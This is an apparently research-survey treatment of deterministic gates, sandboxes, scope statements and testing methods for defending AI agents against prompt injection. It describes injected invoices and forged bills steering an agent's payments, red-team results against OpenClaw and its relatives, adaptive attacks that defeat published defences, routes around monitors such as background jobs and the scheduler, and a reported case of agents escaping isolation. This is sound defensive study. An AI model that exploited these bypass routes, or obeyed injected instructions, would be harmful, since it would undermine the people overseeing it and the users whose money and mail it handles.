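Asking a person to approve the payment lengthens the gap between the rule check and the payment. If the user approves a 300-euro transfer an hour after the assistant requested it, the day's total may have risen since then. Fernandez shows that the guarantee still holds only if the system checks the rules again upon approval, in the same indivisible step as the payment.

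*AID-Guard* (2026) checks authority when it links a request to the user's session, when it issues a permit, and immediately before the effect. If the outside service supports it, the last check and the effect can be a single transaction. Otherwise, repeated checks shorten the gap between check and effect but can't close it.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that issues a grant for one exact action. When the grant is used, the system is formally required to recheck all the conditions, mark the grant as used and carry out the action in a single step, with nothing else happening in between. A second attempt to use the grant fails. A change in the policy's version also cancels the grant, even if the new policy is only stricter in some unrelated way, and the agent has to ask again.

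Wu and colleagues, who all work for a security company, built a small prototype for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, there were 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a revocation ran concurrently with an attempt to use the grant, and no transfer took place after a revocation had taken effect. R3 requires this behaviour. The prototype also gave the expected result in 34 prepared decisions and 15 checks of how grants expire, change and run out.

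The prototype kept its grants in memory and used a single lock for both the grant and the simulated transfer. With a real bank, the gate and the account are in separate databases, and a lock on one doesn't cover the other. The bank would have to offer a conditional transfer, such as "pay 180 euros only if at least 1,000 remain". The bank's check would then be part of the trusted base, because it would enforce part of the rule. Wu and colleagues also state that their requirements don't establish complete mediation or exclusive control of the credentials. An attacker with another route to the bank wouldn't need a grant.

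### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox can cover actions that never become tool calls, because it restricts a program regardless of who wrote it or what its source looks like. If the sandbox around the assistant allows connections only to the gate, a payment hidden inside `run_python` cannot reach the bank directly. In the notation above, the sandbox removes actions from E, while adding a tool to the gate adds actions to C.

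Pirch and colleagues tested how well four open-source agents use protections like these. OpenClaw is the most widely used of the four, and IronClaw is a rewrite of the same idea with more restrictions. Nanobot has a deliberately small code base. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and network rules. The researchers wrote 16 attack scenarios, each starting from a malicious add-on or a person allowed to message the agent.

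The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over commands and added code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, tools and sessions | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of the agent's program, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
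| Limits on outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandboxing row shows the largest difference. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks succeeded against it. At most one attack succeeded against each of the other three. Pirch and colleagues found that small mistakes were enough to let one attack through on IronClaw and one on NemoClaw.

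NemoClaw has the most complete sandbox and network filter of the four, yet 11 attacks succeeded against it. Its sandbox surrounds the whole agent, so it protects the host machine from the agent but doesn't separate one user's conversation from another's. In all four agents, one user could obtain another user's data, and the agent would send messages to people it had no permission to contact. If a network filter allows the messaging service, the agent can message anyone on it. A gate with a rule like R1 could have blocked those messages if the agent had no other way to send them.

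The researchers used each project's recommended settings, so an expert could probably make these agents safer. They ran every agent in its own virtual machine and restored it to a clean state before each test. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened, which is more reliable than the agent's account. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of up to three trials.

All the main tests used one open-weights model from the Qwen family. When the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, although some needed rewording and one failed with GPT-5.5. This supports their view that the weaknesses are mainly in the software around the model. The 16 scenarios are a selection, so the totals don't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed.

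A sandbox adds the operating system and the isolation software to the trusted base, and both are far larger than a gate that compares names and amounts. The trusted base also includes any service that the agent can reach from inside the sandbox if that service can act on the agent's behalf.

### Can any confinement hold a capable model?

The guarantee for a correct gate holds for every model M, including one much more capable than today's. A more capable model can't change the result of a correct comparison of 550 with 500. But it may be better at finding mistakes in the gate, the sandbox or a service that both sides use. The guarantee doesn't cover those mistakes because it assumes that the trusted base works.

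Some critics conclude that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually escape any system meant to contain it. This objection became harder to dismiss in 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke out of isolation and compromised real outside systems.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures show that designers must apply the same principles to the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is inherently ineffective. The paper asks designers to treat the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base. Every interface the agent can reach should withstand hostile requests, just as an operating system must safely handle any request from a malicious program.

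The paper also gives three reasons to prefer explicit policies even if containment is imperfect. People can explain a decision by pointing to a rule. They can check the policy and the code that enforces it against a specification, without waiting for an attack. They can also tighten the policy without losing earlier protection, because if P′ ⊆ P, then P′ excludes every history that P excluded. Retraining a model to fix one weakness does not guarantee that earlier protections remain.

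These advantages are real, but the last one requires correct enforcement, and the objection is that enforcement may be flawed. The dispute therefore depends on whether people can build a trusted base with no mistakes that the agent can exploit. That seems achievable for a small gate whose rules compare recipients and totals. It is much harder for an operating system or a large shared service, and the paper acknowledges that containment that depends on large, general-purpose services is difficult to build and validate.

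A designer can prepare for a failure by placing some limits outside the agent's reach. If the user keeps only 1,000 euros in the account the assistant uses, and the bank allows no overdraft, an agent that escapes its sandbox and steals the key still can't take more than that.

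## How should a gate's scope and non-goals be stated?

The assistant's gate stops payments to strangers, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying an inflated invoice from the plumber, or stop a payment made with a bank key left on the agent's machine. The gate's designer should write down both what it stops and what it doesn't, because anyone who relies on it needs to know. Engineers in older fields of security have required such statements for decades, and most of their rules also suit gates.

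### Two older forms

Internet engineers publish their standards in a numbered series of documents called RFCs, which must include a section on security. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (RFC 3552; Rescorla and Korver, 2003) requires that section to describe "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)" and to divide the in-scope attacks into those the protocol protects against and those it is susceptible to.

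Three of their other rules are useful for gates. If a protocol depends on a lower layer for security, its authors must specify what protection they expect from that layer and what the combined system guarantees. "Run the agent in a sandbox" would fail this rule, but "the sandbox blocks every connection except the one to the gate" would pass. Authors must also describe the residual risk, which is what can still go wrong with the defences in place. Finally, they must cover use on the open Internet without firewalls or justify leaving it out, because people often connect systems designed for closed networks to the Internet. Similarly, an assistant built for a company's internal mail may end up reading mail from strangers.

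Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, a document called a security target defines the security problem in three parts: threats, the organisation's own policies, and assumptions (ISO/IEC, 2023). It then lists what the product must achieve separately from what its surroundings must achieve. According to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), the target has to state "which threats it can counter, along with an explanation why". For the assistant, the gate must refuse a payment to a stranger, and whoever sets up the surroundings must keep spare bank keys off the agent's machine.

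### Seven published statements

Designers of agent defences now publish similar statements, including those for Sapien and Faramesh. Five more come from systems that this comparison adds:

- Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe AgenticRei. Its rules can attach a duty to a permission, such as notifying the head of security after installing software.
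- Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe AgentBound. It combines the agent's access rights, rules signed by the owner, and a website's description of what each action does, and the strictest verdict wins.
- Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, describes a checker with 170 rules that first undoes common ways of disguising a command. It can also pass unclear cases to a model.
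- Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a design in which one component makes each decision, and existing network, identity, device and data controls carry it out.
- He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe a defence that isn't a deterministic gate. For each proposed call, it runs the model again with the commands in outside text weakened, and it blocks the call if the model no longer makes a similar one.

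| System | In scope | Out of scope | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien, by Tiffany and colleagues | Calls outside the user's task, even if an attacker chooses every call | Harmful, mistaken or vague requests; making the agent stop work; leaks through timing and order | Sapien enforces the request without judging it, and controls which calls run but not when |
| Faramesh, by Fatmi | Acting without approval, disguising an action, forging records | Mistaken intentions, the inner workings of tools, misuse by privileged people | Judging intent would undermine determinism and replay |
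| AttriGuard, by He and colleagues | Injection through tool results, even by an attacker who knows the defence | Attacks that need only text; tasks handed over entirely to text that an attacker can edit | In a handed-over task, the attacker can simply add an item |
| AgenticRei, by Joshi and colleagues | Forbidden calls and messages to other agents, including those caused by injection | Manipulation of the agent's reasoning | Resistance to manipulation is a different property, at a different layer |
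| AgentBound, by Kaul and colleagues | Actions that the agent's access rights allow but the owner's rules forbid | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, badly aligned models, hardware side channels | It checks actions and doesn't filter the model's input |
| AgentTrust, by Yang | Accidental destruction, exposed passwords, multi-step leaks, disguised commands | An attacker who controls the agent's software; a compromised sandbox; tampering with the model; content moderation | The checker runs inside the agent's software and complements a sandbox |
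| Five-Plane, by Tallam | Seven threats, including injection, harmful chains of calls and evasion of approval | Model accuracy and alignment, hardware integrity, side channels, denial of service | The design governs delegated actions, and other layers handle the rest |

AgenticRei and AgentBound both sit between the agent and its tools, and both would refuse the payment in the injected invoice if a rule like R1 forbade it, even though their entries look like opposites. (A jailbreak, in the AgentBound row, is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.) Joshi and colleagues put refusing the payment in scope. They compare their gate to an operating system, which can't stop an attacker from tricking someone into running a malicious program but can limit what the program does.

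Kaul and colleagues exclude prompt injection altogether, which seems to conflict with the rest of their paper. Their attacker can reach the agent's "input streams, or prompt space" and induce the agent to act against the owner's wishes. They also treat the agent's software as untrusted because jailbreaks may change its behaviour. Their limitations section suggests they mean that AgentBound can't intercept the injection itself, because it doesn't filter what the model reads.

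Taken literally, the exclusion means that AgentBound does not protect against a payment caused by an injection. A supplier could also use it to excuse any failure that began with an injection, including one caused by a mistake in the gate. A clearer statement would separate the injection from its effect: "An injection can change what the agent proposes, but the gate refuses a forbidden call whatever caused it."

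Assumptions can exclude threats as much as non-goals do. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented, so Sapien's protection doesn't extend to malicious tools, although the list of non-goals doesn't mention such tools. Tallam counts compromised tools among the attackers. Fatmi calls Faramesh "non-bypassable" but assumes that its check lies on every route to an action and that the programs carrying out actions obey its decisions. Those assumptions already rule out a bypass. He suggests making the second one true by issuing narrow credentials only after a call has passed the check. Stating this condition would be more useful than calling the gate "non-bypassable".

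An attack can also be in scope without being fully stopped, which is why Rescorla and Korver's "susceptible" category matters. In tests by He and colleagues, no fixed attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, but 6.6 percent of adaptive ones did when the agent used Gemini 2.5. Yang reports correct verdicts on about 93 percent of disguised commands after a revision of the rules. A scope statement should list measured rates like these separately from guarantees like R1.

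### Three kinds of non-goal

Some harms are beyond what any gate can prevent. Tiffany and colleagues exclude an injection that persuades the agent to stop working, because it produces no unauthorised call for Sapien to refuse. When Joshi and colleagues' AgenticRei permits an action that comes with a duty, it always records the duty but can't make the agent carry it out, so it tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. Rescorla and Korver give the older example of spam, which the protocol that carries email can't recognise because the difference between spam and other mail is "almost entirely social". Better code in the gate won't remove a non-goal of this kind, so the person installing the gate must find another safeguard or accept the risk.

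Other harms are another layer's responsibility. Tallam leaves hardware integrity to systems that verify what a machine is running. Tiffany and colleagues leave harmful requests, such as a request for a scam email, to the model's safety training and content moderation. They also suggest a separate confirmation step for large transfers, because the request alone doesn't reveal how much risk the user would accept. Non-goals like these are reasonable only if the other layer exists and does what the designer expects. The installer can't check this unless the designer has written the expectation down.

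The remaining non-goals are design choices. For example, Costa and colleagues designed FIDES without protection against inferences from its pattern of calls, so that the agent could still send messages after reading a secret.

Excluding intent from Faramesh is partly a choice, although Fatmi describes it as a necessity because judging intent would violate the system's guarantees. A Sapien policy can add a model's judgement to its fixed rules, but those decisions are then no longer deterministic. Someone who cares more about misleading emails than about exact replay might accept that, so a designer who excludes a protection should explain what the gate would lose by including it.

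### When a non-goal excludes the main attack

An honestly stated non-goal can still exclude the attack people most want the gate to stop. One way to check is to find an attacker's easiest route to the asset and see whether the non-goals exclude it. If they do, and no other layer covers that route, the gate isn't suitable for protecting that asset.

The effect of excluding a type of attack depends on what the agent does. He et al. exclude attacks that need only text, such as manipulating an agent into writing a biased review of a scientific paper. This exclusion keeps the most dangerous attacks on a bill-paying assistant in scope, but it removes the main attack on an agent that only reviews papers.

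The other exclusion in He et al. is harder to judge. Suppose the user asks the agent to "Complete the to-do list in this file", and an attacker can edit the file. The paper puts this case out of scope because the attacker can get the agent to do anything by adding an item to the list.

One good argument for the exclusion, which Tiffany and colleagues make for Sapien, is that the user made the list part of the request. Another is that AttriGuard has no evidence to tell the genuine items from the attacker's. If it weakened the commands in the file, the calls for the genuine items would probably disappear along with the attacker's call.

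The exclusion is also limited to cases where the user lets the text fully determine the action or a critical argument. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. An attacker who edits the page can change which of the two gets the email, and that is out of scope. An injection that makes the agent email Carol is still in scope, because the user let the page choose only between Alice and Bob.

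However, errands like the to-do list are a large part of what people want from a general assistant. The exclusion may also cover more than the example suggests. If the user says "pay the electricity bill" and the account number appears only in the bill, the user has arguably let the bill determine the recipient. A forged bill would then be out of scope, even though it is the main attack on the assistant.

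Some protection is still possible. Sapien at least keeps text outside the list from adding calls, and R1 blocks a payment to a stranger even if the list includes one.

The exclusion is fair for AttriGuard, which can't tell the two kinds of item apart and illustrates this limit with an example. It would be too broad for the assistant's gate, because R1, R2 and R3 hold however the user delegates a task. The gate's non-goal can therefore be limited to harm done through calls that those rules permit.

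### A scope statement for the assistant

The statement below is for a careful version of the assistant. The gate runs on its own machine, holds the bank and mail keys, and is the agent's only connection to the outside apart from the service that runs the model.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One assistant with `read_inbox`, `fetch_page`, `send_email` and `transfer`, under version 1 of the rules |
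| Assets | The money in the account, the ability to send mail in the user's name, and, in part, the private contents of the mailbox |
| Attacker | Sends the user email and publishes web pages; at worst, chooses every tool call; can't alter the gate, its lists or its records, or use the user's own logins |
| Guarantee | The gate passes on no email or payment to a recipient who isn't on the approved list (R1), no payment that would take one recipient's total for the day above 500 euros (R2), and no email or payment after it has recorded a revocation (R3) |
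| Trusted base | The gate and its machine, the approved list, the payment record, the clock, the revocation switch, the stored keys, the four tools, the network rules, the bank and the mail service |
| Assumption A1 | No key or logged-in session for the bank or the mailbox is within the agent's reach |
| Assumption A2 | The agent's machine can connect only to the gate and the model service |
| Assumption A3 | The gate handles one call at a time, and counts each payment before sending it |
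| Assumption A4 | The approved list contains account numbers and email addresses that the user has checked |
| Assumption A5 | Each tool does what its arguments specify and nothing else |

In the earlier notation, and with the trusted base working correctly, the claim is

A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A5 ⇒ history(M, x) ∈ P for every model M and every input x.

If one of the assumptions is false, the statement no longer promises anything, although the gate may still refuse many harmful calls. R3 now concerns what the gate passes on, so a payment that it passed on just before the revocation may still go through. That case belongs with the non-goals:

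| Harm not covered | Why | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives the user a false answer or stops paying bills | No gate can prevent it | The user, with a separate program that lists overdue bills |
| A false or harmful email goes to an approved recipient | Fixed rules can't judge what a message means | The model's own defences, in part |
| The bank completes a payment that the gate passed on before a revocation | The gate can't recall it | The user, by calling the bank |
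| Somebody breaks into the gate's machine or the bank | Another layer's job | The gate's administrator; the bank |
| A supplier changes a tool's code | Another layer's job | The administrator, who reviews each update before installing it |
| The plumber sends an inflated invoice | Choice: recording every quote is too much work | The user, by checking payments against quotes |
| Private text leaves in an email to an approved recipient or in a web address | Choice: tracking where text came from would block too many ordinary replies | Nobody |
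| A secret leaks through the timing or order of calls | Choice: a fixed schedule would make the assistant too rigid | Nobody |

Publishing the word "nobody" may be uncomfortable, but it shows users where they need to make a decision. A user with sensitive medical mail might restrict `fetch_page` to a few known sites or keep that mail in a different account.

The statement also needs to state the residual risk. The most money that can be lost is the account balance, as long as the bank allows no overdraft. This limit doesn't depend on A1 to A5. The mailbox has no similar limit, because a leaked letter can't be recovered.

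### What "blocks prompt injection" hides

A shorter description of the same gate would be that it "blocks prompt injection". Suppose that three things go wrong in one week:

1. An injected email gets the assistant to tell the landlord that the user is moving out.
2. With no attacker involved, the assistant misreads a genuine invoice and proposes a payment to an account that isn't on the approved list.
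3. A program on the agent's machine pays an attacker using a bank key that the user had saved there.

Under the short description, the gate failed in the first case and had no role in the second, and it's unclear whether the third counts as a failure. The full statement settles each case. The false email to the landlord is a listed non-goal. The gate refuses the mistaken payment under R1. The saved key violates A1, so the user knows to delete it and have the bank issue a new one.

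"Prompt injection" could mean that the attacker's text reaches the model, that the model obeys it, or that a forbidden call runs. The gate prevents only the forbidden call. "Blocks" could mean either a guarantee under stated assumptions or a high success rate in a test.

### When to revise the statement

A scope statement describes one configuration, and even general threat models need updating. RFC 3552 fixed which threats Internet designers should treat as in and out of scope in 2003, and Arkko and Farrell later drafted additions to it. An agent's configuration can change in an afternoon. Four kinds of change should prompt a review:

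- **A new tool.** If the designer adds `run_python`, the guarantee depends on what its programs can reach. A tool from an outside supplier also puts its description into the model's input and its code into the trusted base.
- **A new credential.** If the user logs in to the bank through a browser on the agent's machine, A1 becomes false even though nobody has touched the gate.
- **A new data source.** If the approved list starts copying entries from a shared address book, everyone who can edit the address book can influence R1. If the inbox starts to receive work mail, the employer's secrets join the assets.
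- **A new agent.** R2 covers a second assistant only if both gates share one payment record.

The guarantee holds for every model M, but the choice of model still matters for the second non-goal in the table, because the model's own defences are the only protection against a harmful email to an approved recipient.

Small changes to the rules can add up as well. Joshi and colleagues describe how financial firms relax an agent's confirmation requirements and raise its limits step by step, but still supervise it as a cautious pilot once it has high-risk powers. In AgenticRei, raising a limit changes the policy, and the system stores each decision with a hash of the policy in force.

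The assistant's designer could use the same idea by storing a hash of the rules and the tool list with the scope statement. The gate would not start if the current hash differed. This check would catch a new tool or a higher limit, but not a new bank login on the agent's machine. Somebody has to look for changes like that by hand, for example whenever anyone installs software or creates an account there.

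## What does a safety claim about a gate mean, and how is it tested?

A safety claim about a gate means that certain actions won't run if certain premises are true. Most tests check only some of those premises. The assistant's scope statement has this conditional form. For gates in general, the premises reduce to three.

| Premise | What must be true | How it could fail for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
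| Mediation | Every action with an effect passes through the gate | A program uses a bank key that the user saved on the agent's machine |
| Correctness | The gate applies its policy without error, and nobody has tampered with it | Two transfers arrive at once, and both find a daily total of zero |
| Adequacy | The policy forbids everything the user wants to forbid | The plumber sends an inflated invoice, and the rules permit the payment |

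Write F for the set of histories that the user wants to rule out. The full claim is then

(E ⊆ C) ∧ (the gate enforces P) ∧ (P ∩ F = ∅) ⇒ the agent's history ∉ F.

If one premise is false, the harm may still not happen, but the claim no longer excludes it.

### How much does the theorem prove?

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states a theorem about this kind of gate. The model picks an action from a finite list, a function σ returns "allow" or "deny", and a trusted adapter turns each allowed action into a real tool call. According to the theorem, if σ is correctly implemented, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. "Correctly implemented" here means that σ is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action.

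The safety claim depends almost entirely on those conditions. If every action goes through σ and a denial always stops the action, it follows immediately that denied actions don't run. But the code of σ can't ensure by itself that every action goes through it, a property called complete mediation. If the machine holds a spare key to the bank, most payments can bypass σ, even though the same code would control every payment on a machine with no other route to the bank.

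The theorem is still useful because its conditions concern ordinary code, network rules and stored keys, which engineers know how to investigate. They don't depend on the model's training, honesty or skill at recognising injections.

The theorem doesn't require the policy to be adequate, so its conclusion covers only actions that the policy denies. Bhattarai and Vu call this authorization security and distinguish it from overall safety. They point out that a user who is allowed to send email can still send harmful email. To claim that the user is safe, a designer has to add the adequacy premise and defend it separately.

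A proof also can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises. Suppose an engineer estimates a 2 percent chance of an unnoticed route around the gate, a 1 percent chance of a serious bug, and a 10 percent chance that the policy omits an important harm. The chance that at least one premise is false is then between 10 and 13 percent. The engineer would gain most by working on the policy.

### What "provably secure" means

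In cryptography, a proof of security typically shows that breaking a system would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, want a similar foundation for agents. (They are a different team from the one that designed the execution grants.)

The threat model treats the language model as the attacker. This attacker knows the rules and how the system checks them. It can lie, split a forbidden plan into harmless-looking steps, and try to change the rules. But it can't rewrite the rules, alter the solver that checks its actions, or act without going through the monitor. The threat model excludes physical attacks on the trusted base and side-channel leaks.

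The theorem says that if the system starts in a state that obeys the rules, every later state obeys them too. The proof takes one action at a time:

1. The solver compares the proposed action with the current state and the rules.
2. If they contradict each other, the system blocks the action, so the state stays as it was and still obeys the rules.
3. If they are consistent, the action runs, and the new state obeys the rules.

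In the worked example, a rule much like R2 caps total transfers at 500. Another rule lets an agent change the limit only if its privilege level is at least 10, and this agent's level is 1. The agent therefore can't exceed the limit by splitting a large transfer into smaller ones or by raising the limit first.

Step 3 assumes that the real action does exactly what the solver's formula describes, which the paper calls structured intent fidelity. Suppose the bank charges a 10-euro fee that the formula leaves out. The solver would approve a transfer of 495 euros, and 505 euros would leave the account. The proof would still be valid, but this assumption would be false.

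The theorem also assumes that the monitor sees every action and that nobody can change the rules. It therefore assumes mediation and much of correctness, and doesn't address adequacy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier proves "the absence of violations against explicitly defined axioms", and that an agent could exploit the absence of a rule the designers forgot to write.

Proofs in cryptography are conditional too, but many systems rely on the same hardness assumption, and mathematicians have spent decades trying to refute it. The assumption that a monitor sees every action on a particular machine has not had that scrutiny, and each installer has to check it again. In the worked example, "provably secure" means that the total provably stays at or below 500 if the monitor sees every transfer and each transfer has its stated effect.

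The experiments add little to the proof, and Wu and colleagues call them illustrative. In the transfer scenario, the system made no mistakes with the five models that produced usable runs. With four of those models, rules that judged each call in isolation were right only half the time. But an ordinary gate with a running total, like the one for R2, would also have caught the split transfers without a solver.

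### The arithmetic of a perfect score

The simplest way to test a gate is with a fixed attack set, a list of attacks that doesn't change in response to the defence. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) tested a firewall for tool calls this way. The firewall extracts the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, and then applies policy rules. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set.

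Suppose those 48 attacks were independent random draws from all the attacks the firewall will face, and that a share p of such attacks gets through. The chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)⁴⁸. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 6 percent.

At 95 percent confidence, a perfect score therefore rules out only success rates above about 6 percent. At 6 percent, an attacker with ten independent attempts would get through at least once about 46 percent of the time. To rule out rates above 1 percent, the firewall would have to block 299 random attacks in a row, and to rule out rates above 0.1 percent, 2,995. Only two of the 48 attacks tried to send data out. By the same calculation, blocking both is compatible with a success rate of up to 78 percent for attacks of that kind.

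Even the 6 percent figure is too generous, because the attacks were curated rather than randomly sampled. Yuan and colleagues took them from techniques documented in earlier benchmarks and by OWASP, an organisation that catalogues common software security risks, and the firewall's patterns cover many of the same techniques. Attackers will also choose attacks that the patterns miss. A request to pay the plumber 480 euros doesn't resemble a malicious database command, so testing more attacks of the same kinds wouldn't reveal that the firewall lets this payment through. Yuan and colleagues state that their evaluation isn't exhaustive and that the firewall may miss new variants.

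Repeating an attack doesn't help much either, because a deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same call in the same state. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, report 110 pilot runs, but these came from 11 tasks, each run twice under each of five configurations. They warn against treating the runs as independent samples.

The firewall also blocked 6 of 500 benign calls, or 1.2 percent. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which one of the patterns wrongly flags as an attack. If errors were independent and occurred at this average rate, an agent making 50 calls would have about a 45 percent chance of at least one false block. That estimate is too low for an agent that often writes such queries, which would be interrupted repeatedly, and probably too high for the assistant, which has no database tool and might never encounter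 this error.

A score on one fixed set may not even carry over to another. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of that name, tested a model trained to resist injections. Attacks succeeded 1.9 percent of the time on AgentDojo and more than four times as often on AgentDyn.

### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, using adaptive attacks tailored to each defence. The defences used special prompts, extra training, separate models that filter text, or test signals hidden from the attacker. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

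The automated attacks repeatedly proposed new text, scored how well it worked, and improved the best candidates. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants. Together, the participants broke all of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search broke 69 percent of them. The researchers conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust. A defence passes a good test when the strongest possible effort to break it fails.

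None of the 12 defenses was a deterministic gate on tool calls. Each depended on how some model responds to text, so an attacker could defeat it with better text. The results show that a near-zero score on fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety, but not that gates would fail in the same way.

The evidence on fixed policies is more encouraging, though limited. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests a defence that enforces a fixed policy while the model generates its output. The attacker could watch the agent's behaviour and revise the injection a limited number of times, but couldn't see the policy. No attack succeeded when the defence used idealised "oracle" policies, although the same attacker compromised the undefended agents. According to the paper, even an attacker who knew the policy could only steer the agent among permitted actions, provided the policy is sound, which is the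 adequacy premise again.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast in over 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A filter written in ordinary code checked the model's answers before the user saw them and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

A gate written in ordinary code can still fail if its rule is too narrow. In Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, an agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and an attacker injected an instruction to include a secret. A rule that checked only the destination let the secret through. They then added a check that refused any upload containing a complete line from a sensitive file. All ordinary uploads still worked, but in a larger set of tasks, two attacks got past the check by sending the secret value without the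 rest of its line.

A strong adaptive test of a gate would therefore look for weaknesses in the assumptions behind its safety claim, not only improve the injected text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* proposes such a test. The attacker knows the policy and can falsify the apparent source of data, persuade a person to approve a call, or learn from the gate's responses. According to the paper, which appeared in June 2026, nobody yet knew whether deterministic monitors would withstand a strong attack of this kind. Progent withstood the paper's own first trial, which used a single attack template.

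### Assuming that the agent is hijacked

A worst-case analysis assumes the injection has worked and examines what the attacker could do next. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts a benchmark's malicious calls directly into an agent's run. Tiffany and colleagues instead search Sapien's policies for any permitted sequence that would achieve the attacker's goal.

With either method, a model that resists injections can't make a weak policy look strong. The assumption is harsh, but some evidence supports it. *Bounded Agents* cites a competition in which all 13 leading models obeyed injected instructions, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent.

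Inserting a fixed malicious call falls slightly short of testing the worst case, though. Some inserted attacks failed even without a defence, because the agent hadn't yet collected the data the call needed. A hijacked agent would collect it first. Searching over whole sequences, as in the Sapien analysis, avoids this problem but may miss a sequence that works.

This kind of test is the most direct check of adequacy. *Bounded Agents* traces four of its cases to an entry missing from the policy, which a designer can then add. The analysis doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed, because that also depends on the model. It can't reveal a route around the gate if the testers consider only calls that go through it.

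### Testing for routes around the gate

Mediation needs a separate test. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) compares a control's own records with the observations of a separate sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's access to files and networks. If an action took effect and the control has no record of deciding on it, the action bypassed the control.

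Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent can act and compare eight designs, ranging from no control to a control inside the kernel. By their analysis, five of the routes bypass every control above the kernel, no matter how many are added. These five include a background program that keeps running after its tool call has ended and a job that the agent hands to the system's scheduler.

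They then replayed 15 fixed actions under each design, with no language model involved. One design combined the agent software's own permission checks with a gateway for tool calls. It checked every tool call, but eight other actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect without any check. A control inside the kernel checked seven of the actions and missed the other eight, including all the tool calls, because nobody had built the necessary hooks for them. A kernel control also works with file paths and network addresses, not recipients and amounts, so it couldn't apply R2.

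The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the analysis is untested. Toyoda and colleagues also point out that a "checked" action may receive the wrong decision. Before each run, their method tries one action that the policy must refuse, and continues only if the control refuses it. Any tester could copy this precaution, since a control that hadn't started properly could distort the results.

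The tests complement each other:

| Test | Mediation | Correctness | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Only for routes that the attacks use | For the listed calls | For the listed harms |
| Adaptive attacker | Yes, if the attacker may look for other routes | Yes, by searching for mistakes | Yes, by searching the permitted calls |
| Hijacked-agent analysis | Assumed | Only if the calls run through the real gate | Yes, directly |
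| Comparison with a kernel sensor | Yes, for the routes exercised | No | No |

All of them also depend on accurate scoring. Singh and Srinivasa checked which files had changed and what the receiving service had received, because a log can record a block even when the data got out by another route. In one of their experiments, the detector that scored the attacks missed three leaks, which the researchers found only by decoding the messages later.

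### How non-goals change a claim

A safety claim about a gate is easier to refute if it states which harms the gate isn't meant to prevent. If the claim is only that "the gate keeps the assistant safe", the designer can always reply that a particular harm wasn't the gate's job. The claim about R1, by contrast, is false if the gate forwards even one payment to an account that isn't on the approved list. Bhattarai and Vu propose success criteria of this kind for injection benchmarks. The gate must let through no call that violates the policy, wrongly block less than 5 percent of actions, and reduce task completion by less than 10 percent. ActGov would miss the last target on AgentDojo, where task completion fell by more than 12 percentage points.

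Non-goals also keep people from applying a result outside its conditions. The full title of *AEGIS* includes "No Tool Call Left Unchecked", but its threat model excludes calls made outside the software it monitors. A reader who knows only the title might install the firewall on a machine where the agent can contact the bank directly, even though the 48 blocked attacks provide no evidence about that route.

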